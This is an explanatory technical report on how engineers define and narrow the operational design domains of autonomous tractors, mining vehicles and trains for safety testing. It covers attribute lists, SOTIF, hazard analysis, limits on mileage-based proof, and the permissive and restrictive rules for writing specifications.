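# Describing and narrowing the operating conditions of autonomous machines for safety testing

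## Why operating conditions must be bounded before testing

Manufacturers now build autonomous tractors, mining trucks and yard vehicles, which drive and often also do their work with nobody at the controls. Before they can sell one, they have to show that it is acceptably safe, and much of the evidence comes from tests. Each test takes place under particular conditions, such as the type of ground, the light and the objects in the way. Engineers therefore first have to state which conditions the machine is meant for, because otherwise they cannot tell which tests are relevant or when they have tested enough. Carmakers call that statement an operational design domain (ODD), and makers of off-road machines are adapting the idea.

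*Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes the range of conditions that farm machines face. A machine that works the soil has little or no vegetation around it, while a harvester drives into a standing crop. Dry straw and soil fill the air with dust, and damp weather exposes sensors to mud, water droplets and fog. A person may walk upright across open stubble or crouch behind a heap of straw. A single tractor can meet most of these conditions within a year, and several can occur together, as when dust hangs in the air at dusk while somebody stands half hidden at the field edge. Nobody can test every combination, because each further condition multiplies their number.

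### The conditions and the task

SAE International, an engineering society, defined the two terms that carmakers use to limit the conditions they test. Both come from its standard J3016, best known for the six levels of driving automation. One is the operational design domain (ODD), which consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can be limits of weather, place or time of day, or things that must be present or absent, such as a certain type of road or traffic. The British standards body BSI reproduces the J3016 definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

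The other term is the dynamic driving task (DDT), which covers what the system has to do within those conditions. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of J3016, defines the DDT as all the real-time functions a vehicle needs in traffic. These are steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and signals. The DDT excludes choosing a destination and scheduling a trip.

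Each test pairs a part of the task with a condition under which the machine performs it, such as detecting a person in dust or holding a straight line on a wet slope. If the manufacturer leaves dense fog out of the operational design domain (ODD), the machine no longer has to perform any part of its task well in dense fog. The manufacturer only has to show that the machine notices the fog and stops. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, gives two road examples. A slow shuttle may have an ODD of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system may have an ODD of only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. The two vehicles will meet different situations, so they need different tests.

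Tightly bounded operating conditions also allow a machine to be more autonomous. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the examples of driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages, which manage without human supervision because so little can happen around them. In very open surroundings, only lower levels of automation are generally possible. However, tight bounds also limit how often a machine can be used. A tractor that may work only on dry, flat, empty fields will sit idle for much of the season.

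None of this applies to farms unchanged, because ISO and SAE wrote their definitions for roads with public access. They also list "autonomous" as a word to avoid, although the farm machinery industry uses it freely. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes how farm machines differ from cars. A trailed sprayer can be more than 48 m wide. Farm machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop within a short distance, which makes testing easier. But cultivating, mowing and chopping change the field while the machine is in it, which makes testing harder. SAE's definition of the driving task does not cover operating a cultivator, and a description of a road does not have to account for dust raised by the vehicle itself.

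Felske and colleagues give the example of a tractor cultivating a stubble field, which means loosening the top layer of soil after the harvest. The tractor must work around the clock anywhere in Europe as long as no rain, snow or hail falls, on stubble up to 15 cm high and to a depth of 15 cm. It only has to detect people. The researchers consider even this description too vague to test against.

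### Unsafe with a fault, and unsafe without one

A machine can injure someone when a part fails, or even when every part works as the engineers intended. Safety engineers treat these cases separately, and the difference explains why operating conditions matter so much for machines that rely on sensors.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) repeats the carmakers' definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. On the stubble field, a corroded connector might cut the signal to the brake valve, so that the tractor keeps rolling after its computer has ordered a stop. Farm machinery has its own standard for such cases, ISO 25119, and the scope in *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (ISO, 2023) covers tractors, "self-propelled ride-on machines" and the implements they carry or pull. The term "ride-on"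 implies a rider, whom the industry wants to remove.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers the second case. ISO defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or performance that is inadequate for the situation. Felske and colleagues give a hypothetical tractor example in which a person more than two metres tall stands at the edge of the field, and the detection algorithm may classify that person as a tree even though the camera and software are both working. ISO acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, but treats it separately because the remedies differ. In ISO 26262, its functional safety standard for cars, ISO assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only departures from it.

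ISO uses the term "triggering condition" for something that turns a SOTIF weakness into an accident, such as dust, low sun or an unusually tall pedestrian. A team can do much of the search for a bad connector on a workbench, but it cannot find a triggering condition without a list of the conditions in which the machine will work. An ODD is built from that list. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles in series production, so a tractor maker who uses it is applying it outside its scope.

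In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers list hazardous events and rate each by how severe the injury is likely to be, how often the situation arises, and whether anybody could still prevent the harm. The ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. For example, a tractor might fail to stop for a person on the headland, the strip at the end of the field where it turns. The injury could be fatal. The situation is rare on a remote field but common on one that a public footpath crosses. A driver could prevent the harm by braking, but if the tractor has no driver, only the person in its way can still act.

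The example also shows that the HARA and the ODD depend on each other. Widening the ODD to include footpaths raises the rating, and if the machine cannot satisfy that rating, engineers have a reason to exclude footpaths again. Felske and colleagues describe this dependency as cyclical and expect engineers to go through the cycle more than once. Published farm examples come from an earlier kind of machine. One, which DIN, the German standards institute, lists in a contents page, analyses the transmission of a forage harvester. It assesses two component faults, in which the machine stops unintentionally or does not move when commanded. The list for a driverless machine also has to include events in which no component fails.

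A hazardous event is still too loose to run as a test. Engineers get from one to the other through three levels of scenario:

- A functional scenario is a situation in words: a tractor cultivates a stubble field at midday, dust rises over the headland, and a person stands at the edge, partly hidden by crop residue.
- A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, for instance stubble of 0 to 15 cm, a tractor speed of 4 to 12 km/h, visibility of 20 to 200 m and a person 5 to 40 m away.
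- A concrete scenario fixes each value, say 12 cm, 8 km/h, 60 m and 18 m, and a test crew can set it up on a field.

Felske and colleagues call their examples logical scenarios but write them as plain sentences with almost no ranges, so most are functional scenarios by the stricter definition. Either way, the ODD sets the limits. If it ends at 15 cm of stubble, the range for that parameter ends there too.

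### Why nobody can simply drive until safety is proven

Instead of describing the operating conditions in detail, developers could run the machine under supervision, count the accidents, and release it once its record is good enough. Researchers have calculated how long this would take for cars.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, started from the record of human drivers in the United States: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They first asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure and *C* is the confidence, the distance is

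*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

With *C* at 0.95, this comes to roughly three times the average distance between two deaths, or 275 million miles. This is the most lenient test, since it assumes a perfect record. They also asked how far the fleet must drive to estimate its own rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. The last calculation also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

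| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

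A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Minor crashes happen often enough that a developer can learn something about them in a reasonable time, but deaths are too rare for that.

The corresponding German estimate, also from 2016, is for a motorway function. German motorways had one fatal accident per 662 million km. A system that is actually twice as safe as human drivers would have to cover about ten times that distance, or 6.6 billion km, to have an even chance of showing at the usual 5% error level that it is safer at all. It would probably have about five fatal accidents on the way. The test must be longer on roads where human drivers are safer. Over all German roads, there is one fatal accident per 210 million km, so the same proof would take 2.1 billion km.

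Not everybody accepts that billions of miles are needed. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used real crash data to calculate the distance required to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes. The result was only millions of miles for California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. The disagreement is probably partly due to Young and Kalra and Paddock setting out to prove different things, since Kalra and Paddock's own figure for a perfect record is also in the millions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, the writer instead questions the assumption of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The writer still agrees that distance alone is a very slow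 way to prove safety.

The objection about fleet size is fair for carmakers that sell a million vehicles a year, but it assumes the vehicles are already on the road, when the question was whether to allow them there. It helps tractor makers even less, because their prototype fleets are small and stubble fields can be cultivated for only part of the year. A change to the software, or arguably to the implement behind the tractor, also makes it doubtful that the earlier test hours are still relevant.

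Accident rates per distance or hour have a further weakness, which seems the most serious one for off-road machines. They average over whatever conditions happened to occur. Ten thousand accident-free hours in dry weather are poor evidence of how safe a machine is in fog. To judge what those hours show, someone has to record the conditions in which the machine ran, which is already a start on describing its operating conditions. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road driving with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warn that some uncertainty will remain even then.

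### How the farm machinery industry came to the problem

For more than a decade, start-ups, smaller firms and research projects presented most of the autonomous farm machines, while the large manufacturers held back. Happich and colleagues report that this changed drastically in roughly the two years before their paper. In early 2024, the electronics committee of the VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, held a workshop on highly automated farm machines with the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF). The AEF is an international industry body that works on getting tractors and implements of different brands to communicate.

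Happich and colleagues report that the participants judged the test cases in ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machinery, insufficient for bringing autonomous machines safely to market. They don't say which test cases fall short or how. The judgment still carries some weight because manufacturers sit on these committees and would have benefited from declaring the standard good enough.

The VDMA set up a group on sensor testing, mainly for detecting people, which aims to produce at least an ISO technical specification. The group is meant to test complete systems, including the software and safety functions, although testing the sensor alone would be easier. In April 2024, the AEF started a project team to design an architecture that lets autonomous machines from different makers work together. CEMA, the European manufacturers' association, was already running an initiative on the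 safety of autonomous functions.

Happich and colleagues trace most of the obstacles to three open questions: what functional safety requires when no driver is present, which sensors a machine needs and how to evaluate them, and who is liable when one company builds the tractor and another the implement. They then ask the working groups three more specific questions, whose answers all need something like an ODD: how to define the system's operational range, what realistic scenarios arise in the various kinds of farm work, and which static and dynamic cases need testing.

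They say the industry needs tools to characterise a machine's operating conditions broadly and then narrow them to a specific environment. In January 2025 no standard ODD for agriculture existed. That November, Felske and colleagues proposed a form for one, the Ag-ODD, which describes the work process as well as the surroundings. Happich and Schöning are among those colleagues, so the call for such tools and the first detailed response come from largely the same group of researchers.

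Engineers work in a fixed order. They list the conditions the machine may meet, write down which of them lie inside the boundary, and narrow the list to one environment. They compare the result with records of real operation, choose a feasible number of tests, and run them outdoors. They must then keep the machine inside the tested conditions and show the evidence to whoever must approve it.

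## Listing the conditions a machine may meet

Engineers describe operating conditions as attributes, which are individual conditions such as slope, visibility or crop height. The initial list of attributes should cover the whole operational domain, meaning everything the machine might encounter wherever farmers could use it, including conditions the team already expects to rule out. If the list omits fog, for example, the team won't set a limit for it, and the prototype may first encounter fog in a farmer's field.

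Few teams need to write their list of conditions from scratch, because carmakers and road safety researchers have already published several. A tractor maker, for example, can copy one, remove the conditions that don't apply in a field, and add those specific to farm work. However, every published list has gaps, which differ from list to list.

### Three automotive starting points

The most formal list is in ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023). It has three top-level categories. Scenery elements stay in one place, like a road or a traffic light. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because its location does not change. Environmental conditions are the weather, particles in the air, light, and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements move, and they include the automated vehicle itself.

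Each of these categories branches into narrower ones. Slope, for instance, falls under scenery, then drivable area, then geometry, then the longitudinal plane, where it is listed as up-slope, down-slope or level. A team may add its own branches if it can justify where it puts them.

ISO based this structure on PAS 1883, a 2020 BSI specification. Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues at Mälardalen University (2022) describe its main branches in *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)*. PAS 1883 already lists sand and dust under particulates, along with smoke, water droplets and volcanic ash. It puts vegetation among the fixed road structures, next to street lights and street furniture, which makes sense for a roadside tree but is odd for a crop.

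PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated cars, used six layers instead. Felske and colleagues list them as road topology, infrastructure, temporary changes, dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The project needed the layers mainly to store test scenarios in a common format. They overlap heavily with ISO's categories but have two advantages. The separate layer for temporary changes makes a team more likely to ask what could differ from the map this week, and the layer for digital information can hold the map itself or a route planned in advance.

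The longest of the three lists is in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019). It responds to the American road safety agency NHTSA, which had described operating conditions in terms of road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik had found in their own projects that the "other" items could be extensive and hard to think of without experience. Their checklist covers operating conditions, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and the handling of faults.

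Many of its entries cover the less orderly aspects of driving, such as the customs by which road users negotiate who goes first, people who have not noticed that the vehicle is automated, and a tanker half full of liquid. It also includes dust clouds and falling leaves, which a sensor may mistake for an obstacle, and farm machinery and farm animals, which a car may meet unexpectedly.

Much of this is not an operating condition in SAE's sense, since a bald tyre or a scratched lens belongs to the vehicle. The wider scope is still useful for off-road machines, because the same dry weather can put dust in the air, which is an operating condition, and on the lens, which degrades the sensor.

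The differences become clearer when one sorts some conditions from the stubble field, where the example tractor is cultivating, into the three schemes.

| Condition on the stubble field | ISO 34503 | PEGASUS | Koopman and Fratrik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the headland | Scenery, drivable area geometry | Layer 1, topology | Terrain |
| Construction site at the field edge | Scenery, temporary structures | Layer 3, temporary changes | Deviations from the map |
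| Walker who has not noticed the tractor | Dynamic elements, without the inattention | Layer 4, dynamic objects, without the inattention | People unaware of the machine |
| Dust in the air | Environment, particulates | Layer 5, environment | Visibility, false detections |
| Outdated field map | No clear place | Layer 6, digital information | Stale map data |
| Mud on the camera | No clear place | No clear place | Sensor degradation |
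| Soil that the last pass loosened | A type of surface | A state of the ground | Terrain |

A team could therefore take its structure from ISO 34503 and use Koopman and Fratrik's checklist to look for omissions. The bottom row would remain a problem, because all three schemes can record loose soil, but none can record that the tractor loosened it or that the other half of the field is still firm.

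### What a farm machine adds

The differences in size, speed and work that Felske and colleagues name between farm machines and cars each alter the list.

A sprayer 48 m wide reaches 24 m to either side of its centre line, whereas a car's width only has to fit inside a lane. The sprayer's list of conditions therefore has to include anything beside its path, such as poles, overhanging branches and people. It also has to include any slope across the working width, because one end of the boom may come close to the ground while the other is high above it.

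The tractor's low speed shortens the list. If a machine takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it stops from 20 km/h in about 11 m. A car with the same reaction time and braking needs about 156 m to stop from 100 km/h. The tractor maker can therefore describe the ground near the machine in detail and leave out much of what a car maker has to describe about the road ahead.

The machine's work needs a new kind of entry in the list. Felske and colleagues keep the three-part structure but rename the scenery category "operational context" and split it into scenery and process. The process is the farm work as seen from the field, such as cultivating, sowing or harvesting. It excludes storing the harvest and anything that happens inside the machine, such as the flow of grain through a combine harvester.

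They also draw the line between scenery and environment differently from ISO. Scenery covers anything a person could alter with a finite amount of effort, while environment covers what nobody could reasonably alter, such as temperature or cloud. They put dust from the work under environment too, which is debatable because a driver can reduce dust by slowing down. Felske and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, since one of their example scenarios has dust on the layer for objects and another has it on the layer for weather and light. A team that copies the scheme should decide where dust belongs so that engineers don't list it twice with different limits.

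To describe change, the researchers introduce the condition-dependent variable. It consists of a start attribute, one or more triggers, and an end attribute. The start and end use attributes that are already on the list, so the list doesn't grow. (Felske and colleagues call the trigger a "triggering condition", but not in the sense that ISO 21448 gives the term.)

In one example, the start attribute is a crop height of 70 cm, the trigger is contact with the cutter bar, and the end attribute is a crop height of 20 cm. This change affects how much of a person in the field is visible. Somebody crouching to a height of 90 cm shows only the top 20 cm of their body above the standing crop, but 70 cm once the machine has cut the crop around them.

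The two heights are also present in the field at the same time, and the edge between them moves with every pass. A description with a single crop height would leave out one of the two detection problems, as well as the case where a person steps out of the standing crop into the stubble just ahead of the machine.

A trigger can be an elapsed time, as when stubble turns green in the weeks after harvest, a change of state or any other measurable event. One attribute can have several such variables, for example one for normal harvesting and one for lodged grain, which wind or rain has flattened. The condition in which one job leaves the field can also be the starting condition for the next. The combine harvester leaves stubble, and the cultivator turns the stubble field into a cultivated field. One could describe dust in the same way, with visibility falling from one value to another when the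 cultivator crosses dry soil, so that the list would show how the work affects the sensor's view.

For test scenarios, Felske and colleagues add a matching seventh layer to the six from PEGASUS. It holds processes that permanently change the other layers, while temporary changes, such as a construction site, have their own layer. Because the work now appears in both the operating conditions and the scenarios, engineers can compare the two item by item. The researchers say they chose the PEGASUS layers because industry already uses them widely, and that other systematic ways of producing scenarios would also work.

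So far, this is only a proposal. Its examples are invented, and the researchers call them highly simplified and expect a description for a production machine to be much more complex. The case for a process category also has support from railway researchers, who had arrived at something similar a year earlier.

### What mines, railways and soil engineers list

Mining companies have run large machines close to people for decades, and one of their lists of conditions starts from accidents. It comes from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), an industry body set up in 2006 to influence how manufacturers design mining equipment (Egan, 2023, *ICMM ICSV Update CA Forum*). EMESRT's Performance Requirement 5A concerns systems that stop vehicles from hitting people, equipment or each other.

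As Felske and colleagues summarise it, the document identifies unwanted events, such as a vehicle striking a person, and relates them to the circumstances in which the system must work. These include dust, lighting and terrain, and whether the machine is reversing, starting up or shutting down. Storyboards show specific situations, such as one vehicle following another too closely, a blind approach, or a pedestrian walking into the work area. Each storyboard gives the system's expected behaviour, the ways it could fail, and the surrounding conditions that could affect it.

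Machine states such as start-up are easy to overlook in a list that begins with weather and ground. On the stubble field, they would include the tractor restarting after a stop, possibly with somebody standing behind the cultivator. The operator's workload, one of EMESRT's factors, means something different when nobody sits in the cab. It might then refer to the workload of a supervisor who watches five tractors on a screen.

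Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues took a different approach for underground mines. They kept PAS 1883 as the base and went through ISO 17757, the safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, clause by clause. Wherever a clause linked a hazard to the surroundings, they checked whether PAS 1883 had a matching attribute. They added attributes for the power supply, because ISO 17757 lists loss of electrical power as a possible source of hazards, and for the link to the supervisor system, because it covers communication with the control room. They also added attributes for ventilation, tunnel lights, loading and dumping areas, places where two machines can pass, and the means of controlling who enters.

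Some road attributes changed their role. Rain does not fall beyond the entrance of a tunnel, but it can leave standing water on the floor.

The researchers then tried part of the checklist on a real tunnel, where autonomous haulers were to carry material from an ore extraction site to gravel storage. The mine operators selected a single lane for both directions, virtual fences and electronic tags instead of physical barriers, and traffic that included untracked people and vehicles, provided somebody escorted them. Filling in the checklist raised questions that the operators then had to answer about how many machines fit into a passing place, how a hauler would detect a virtual fence, and how the site should handle people it does not track.

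One tunnel and one industrial partner are weak evidence that the list is complete, and the researchers want more case studies. But the method is easy to copy, and a tractor maker could go through the farm machinery standard ISO 18497 in the same way. Control over access is one condition that would differ. Mine operators can track or escort visitors, but farmers mostly can't control who enters a field, for example when a public footpath crosses it.

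*A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sorts the automotive attributes into those that transfer directly to railways, those that need adapting and those that must be dropped. It keeps curves, slopes and most surface conditions. It drops the edge of the drivable area, because a train cannot leave its rails, and replaces lanes with attributes such as track gauge and the space that must stay clear around a train. It also lists the colour of the rails. Most rails are bare or rusty steel, but some are white to keep them cool, and a camera system that has never encountered a white rail might misread it.

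Their main departure is a fourth top-level category for operational tasks, such as letting passengers on and off at a stop. A train driver also monitors the train, talks to the dispatcher and diagnoses faults, none of which is in SAE's definition of the driving task. This category only partly resembles the process category. A railway task is something the system has to do, and it usually leaves the track as it was, whereas farm work changes the place where the machine will drive next. A list for a tractor probably needs both categories, since the tractor also has to lift the cultivator at the headland and notice when straw has blocked it.

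Soil engineers have precise terms for describing soft ground. The International Society for Terrain-Vehicle Systems (ISTVS) defines soil properties such as moisture content, bulk density and cohesion (how firmly the particles hold together). Its standards also define terms for how a vehicle behaves on that soil, including wheel slip, sinkage (how deep the vehicle sinks) and drawbar pull (the force left over for towing). According to Felske and colleagues, the standards include test methods, so two teams that report sinkage should mean the same thing.

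NATO's AMSP-06, a guide to predicting where military vehicles can drive, puts such properties on a grid map together with slope, vegetation and snow. Users can then calculate the probability that a vehicle will get across, instead of a plain yes or no. They can also mark each terrain value as measured, inferred or notional. A farm list could easily include the same labels. A soil moisture reading from this morning is more reliable than a guess based on last week's weather. Both terrain documents deal mainly with whether a vehicle can move and offer little on whether it will detect a person.

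### How lists go wrong

A common fault is to list an attribute that nobody can measure, such as "good weather" or "heavy dust". Two engineers standing in the same field can disagree about whether these terms apply. ISO therefore requires whoever writes the list to give an objective measurement for every attribute. It gives the example of light rain, defined as less than 2.5 mm per hour.

Some attributes have a unit but cannot be measured while the machine is working. For example, a technician can determine the cohesion of soil with a shear test, but a tractor cannot do so while driving. ISO also calls for attributes to be defined so that the automated system can tell whether it is still within their limits, although a safety operator or dispatcher may keep watch during trials. A team should therefore note who or what will measure each attribute, and how often. A farmer can measure stubble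 height with a ruler before work starts, but visibility needs continuous measurement because it can drop within seconds when the wind turns and blows the tractor's own dust forward.

Tree-shaped lists also tend to miss interactions between conditions. Low sun goes in the branch for light and dust in the branch for particulates, each with its own limit. A camera may pick out a person against a low sun in clear air, or in moderate dust under a grey sky. But when low sun shines through the dust, the particles scatter light into the lens, and the person's outline can disappear. Koopman and Fratrik warn that combinations of factors can have dangerous results even after a team has dealt with each factor individually.

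ISO requires engineers to write down dependencies between attributes, and gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain. This covers interactions that somebody already knows about, but finding the others takes deliberate work. A group of engineers and farmers could discuss all 435 pairs from a list of 30 attributes in a few days, but the same list contains 4,060 sets of three. It helps to group attributes by what they affect, such as the camera's view or the grip of the tyres, and to look for combinations within each group first.

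A list of conditions can also be too long to use. *SCALOFT* (Proma, 2025) analyses a drone that flies in an underground mine. Its model of the mine has branches for airflow, visibility, moisture, temperature, dust, light, methane, machinery, crew, and the materials of the roof, walls and floor. These combine in thousands of ways, and simulating every combination would often take too many resources. A later paper on mine drones, *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026), calls it practically impossible to ensure safety there by exhaustive testing alone.

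The conditions a machine may meet can combine in far more than thousands of ways. Twenty attributes with only three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Testing them all at one per minute, day and night, would take more than 6,600 years.

Even a long list may be incomplete. Koopman and Fratrik call their checklist "almost certainly incomplete", and ISO accepts that no practical description will cover everything that occurs in a real place. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that surroundings also change, so new attributes may emerge after a team has finished its list. On a farm, for example, a new crop variety might have taller straw, or delivery drones might start landing at the field edge.

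*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) reduces the categories and attributes to a necessary minimum, so that a short row of codes describes a whole system. For example, one code stands for motorways without construction sites and another for country roads. These codes help compare two vehicles, but nobody could derive a test from them.

It is probably better to keep more than one list. After reviewing standards, industry reports and research, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, concluded that a single ODD description cannot support all the uses engineers have for it, because those uses make very different demands. A tractor maker can keep the long list and draw shorter ones from it for particular purposes. The most important purpose for the farm machinery industry at present is detecting people.

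### A shorter list for detecting people

The VDMA's group on sensor testing is working on such an extract, which Happich and colleagues call a detection-centred attribute list. It is meant to map the many properties of a field, including crop type, soil condition and the shape of the ground, to a few features that affect the sensors. The engineer then describes the field by how it affects the sensor's view of a person.

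On the stubble field, the mapping might look like this. The grouping and the measures are illustrations, not the group's own.

| Conditions on the field | Effect on detection | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Crop type, stubble height, heaps of straw | Hide part of the person | Share of the body that is visible |
| Soil type, moisture, wind, working speed | Fill the air with dust | Visibility in metres |
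| Time of day, cloud, direction of travel | Cause glare or leave too little light | Brightness and angle of the sun |
| Slope, ruts, hollows | Tilt the sensor or hide low ground | Distance over which the ground is in view |
| Mud, drizzle, insects | Cover the lens | Share of the lens that is dirty |

The left-hand column contains 16 conditions, and the table has only five rows. If each condition took three values, there would be about 43 million combinations. If each row counted as one feature with three values, there would be 243. The shorter list also makes some interactions easier to see, because low sun and dust are now close together and both reduce contrast in the same camera. It also solves part of the measurement problem, since nobody has to determine soil type, moisture and wind separately if a sensor can measure visibility.

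The group is taking two approaches to the task. The first starts from the operating conditions and works towards the sensors. The second starts from existing sensor standards and the physics of each sensor, and assesses how useful they are on a farm. Happich and colleagues find that IEC 61496, the established standard for protective sensors, is mostly meant for indoor and industrial uses, while IEC TS 62998 is more helpful because it covers outdoor uses. The group wants the second approach to produce a list of the quantities to measure, the accuracy required and the objects to use as test targets.

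Merging conditions is risky because the merged conditions may not be equivalent. Wet and dry straw of the same height hide the same share of a person, but they can reflect a laser beam differently. Dust that blocks a camera's view may barely affect a radar. The short list therefore depends on which sensors the machine has, and a manufacturer that replaces a camera with a laser scanner has to check the mapping again. In January 2025 the group was still working on its list, and Happich and colleagues reported that the tests became harder to standardise as the conditions came closer to those of a real field.

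A list built around detection also leaves out hazards unrelated to detection. On a wet slope, the tractor may detect a walker in time to brake but still slide into them because the tyres lose their grip. The team can remove soil moisture from the detection list once it measures dust directly, but has to keep it on the list for braking.

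## Writing the boundary so that inside and outside are clear

Engineers turn the list of attributes into an operational design domain (ODD) by adding statements that set limits, such as a maximum stubble height. Together, these statements must make clear whether any given situation is inside or outside the ODD. Otherwise, two test engineers could disagree about whether a damp field at dusk is inside, and only one of them would test there.

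### The ODD as part of a larger space

Ali Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center sets out the logic in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Each attribute has a set *D* of possible values. A situation takes one value from each set, and the operational domain (OD) contains every combination:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* gives an example of an operational domain with three types of road (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day. These combine into six situations, including a rural road at night.

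A statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, as in "stubble height ≤ 15 cm", and is either true or false in a given situation. Engineers join statements with "and" and "not" to form a specification. The ODD consists of the situations in which the specification is true:

ODD = { *x* ∈ OD | Spec(*x*) = true }

The ODD is therefore different from its specification. Stubble height alone can take infinitely many values between 0 and 15 cm, so the tractor's ODD is an infinite set, but its specification may fit on a page. Shakeri also objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" for lists such as the one in ISO 34503, because a new camera changes a vehicle's ODD but not the list of conditions that engineers can describe.

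Even experts make slips when they translate sentences into formulas. Shakeri's example system may drive "up to" 60 km/h in the text, but the formula requires a speed below 60 km/h, so the two disagree at exactly 60. In a larger slip, ASAM's OpenODD concept paper defines "too cold" as below 20 °C in the text and in one version of the code, but as below −20 °C in the other.

### Conditions that nobody mentioned

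No specification mentions every condition, so engineers need a rule for those it leaves out. ASAM offers two. A condition that is on the list of attributes but not in the specification is inside the ODD in permissive mode and outside it in restrictive mode. A blank specification therefore includes every listed condition in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode.

The permissive rule can let in conditions that nobody considered. In ASAM's example, the list has four kinds of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. If somebody later adds a fifth, cloudburst, permissive mode includes it immediately, even though nobody has tested the machine in a cloudburst or edited its specification. Restrictive mode keeps cloudbursts outside until an engineer includes them.

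*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, proposes tying every ODD description to one version of the language, so that anyone who moves the description to a later version can see what has changed in its meaning. The paper also points out that the restrictive rule fits SAE's definition better, because nobody specifically designs a system for a condition they did not foresee.

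For simplicity, Shakeri makes the permissive assumption that a vehicle may operate in any condition its specification does not mention. If the specification omits smoke, for example, the vehicle may drive in any amount of it. But a reader can't tell whether the team left smoke out because the vehicle's sensors work well in it, because the vehicle has no smoke detector, or because nobody thought of it.

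The restrictive rule avoids this but takes far more work, since engineers have to list every crop, soil and object they want to include. It is also awkward for quantities that always have a value, such as temperature. Under a strict reading, a specification that omits temperature would exclude every field. Engineers must then write "temperature: any", which is tedious but gives reviewers an explicit choice to question.

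The restrictive rule also does not help a computer notice something missing from the list. In Shakeri's formula, a situation *x* has values only for the listed attributes. If delivery drones are not listed, a field with a drone on it and the same field without one are the same *x*, so the formula gives the same answer for both. Under the rule, the drone is still formally outside the operating conditions, which may matter when people argue about responsibility after an accident.

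ASAM suggests using restrictive mode for the specification as a whole, especially when the ODD is narrow, and lets engineers include or exclude particular conditions in individual statements. It also recommends setting numerical limits in either mode. For example, a permissive specification that does not mention lane width would include 1.5 m lanes, which are too narrow for most vehicles.

### Using levels of detail to save work

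In their Ag-ODD, Felske and colleagues look for a compromise between the two modes. They borrow levels of detail from CityGML, a standard for three-dimensional city models, in which a user can choose a coarse or a fine description of the same thing. At a low level of detail, an attribute might be "tractor". At higher levels, engineers divide it into sub-attributes such as colour and power.

Their default rule treats the whole Ag-ODD as restrictive and each mentioned attribute as permissive. An attribute that engineers don't mention is outside. Once they mention it, all its sub-attributes are inside unless they add a limit. Felske and colleagues explain this with three descriptions: all tractors, green tractors, and green tractors under 200 kW. Applied to five machines, the rule gives these answers:

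| Machine | "Tractors" | "Green tractors" | "Green tractors under 200 kW" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tractor, 150 kW | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Green tractor, 250 kW | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Green tractor, 150 kW, on wheels | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Green tractor, 150 kW, on rubber tracks | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Green combine harvester, 150 kW | Outside | Outside | Outside |

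If a description of the operating conditions lists tractors but not harvesters, harvesters are outside the boundary. Tracked tractors are inside it, as long as the description doesn't restrict what tractors run on. Engineers can therefore write "tractors" instead of listing every model, and add detail only where they want to exclude something.

Felske and colleagues still call the attribute permissive after adding the 200 kW limit, even though the limit excludes more powerful tractors, because the tractors below it may differ in every other way. They reserve "restrictive" for an attribute that allows no variation, such as one specific model.

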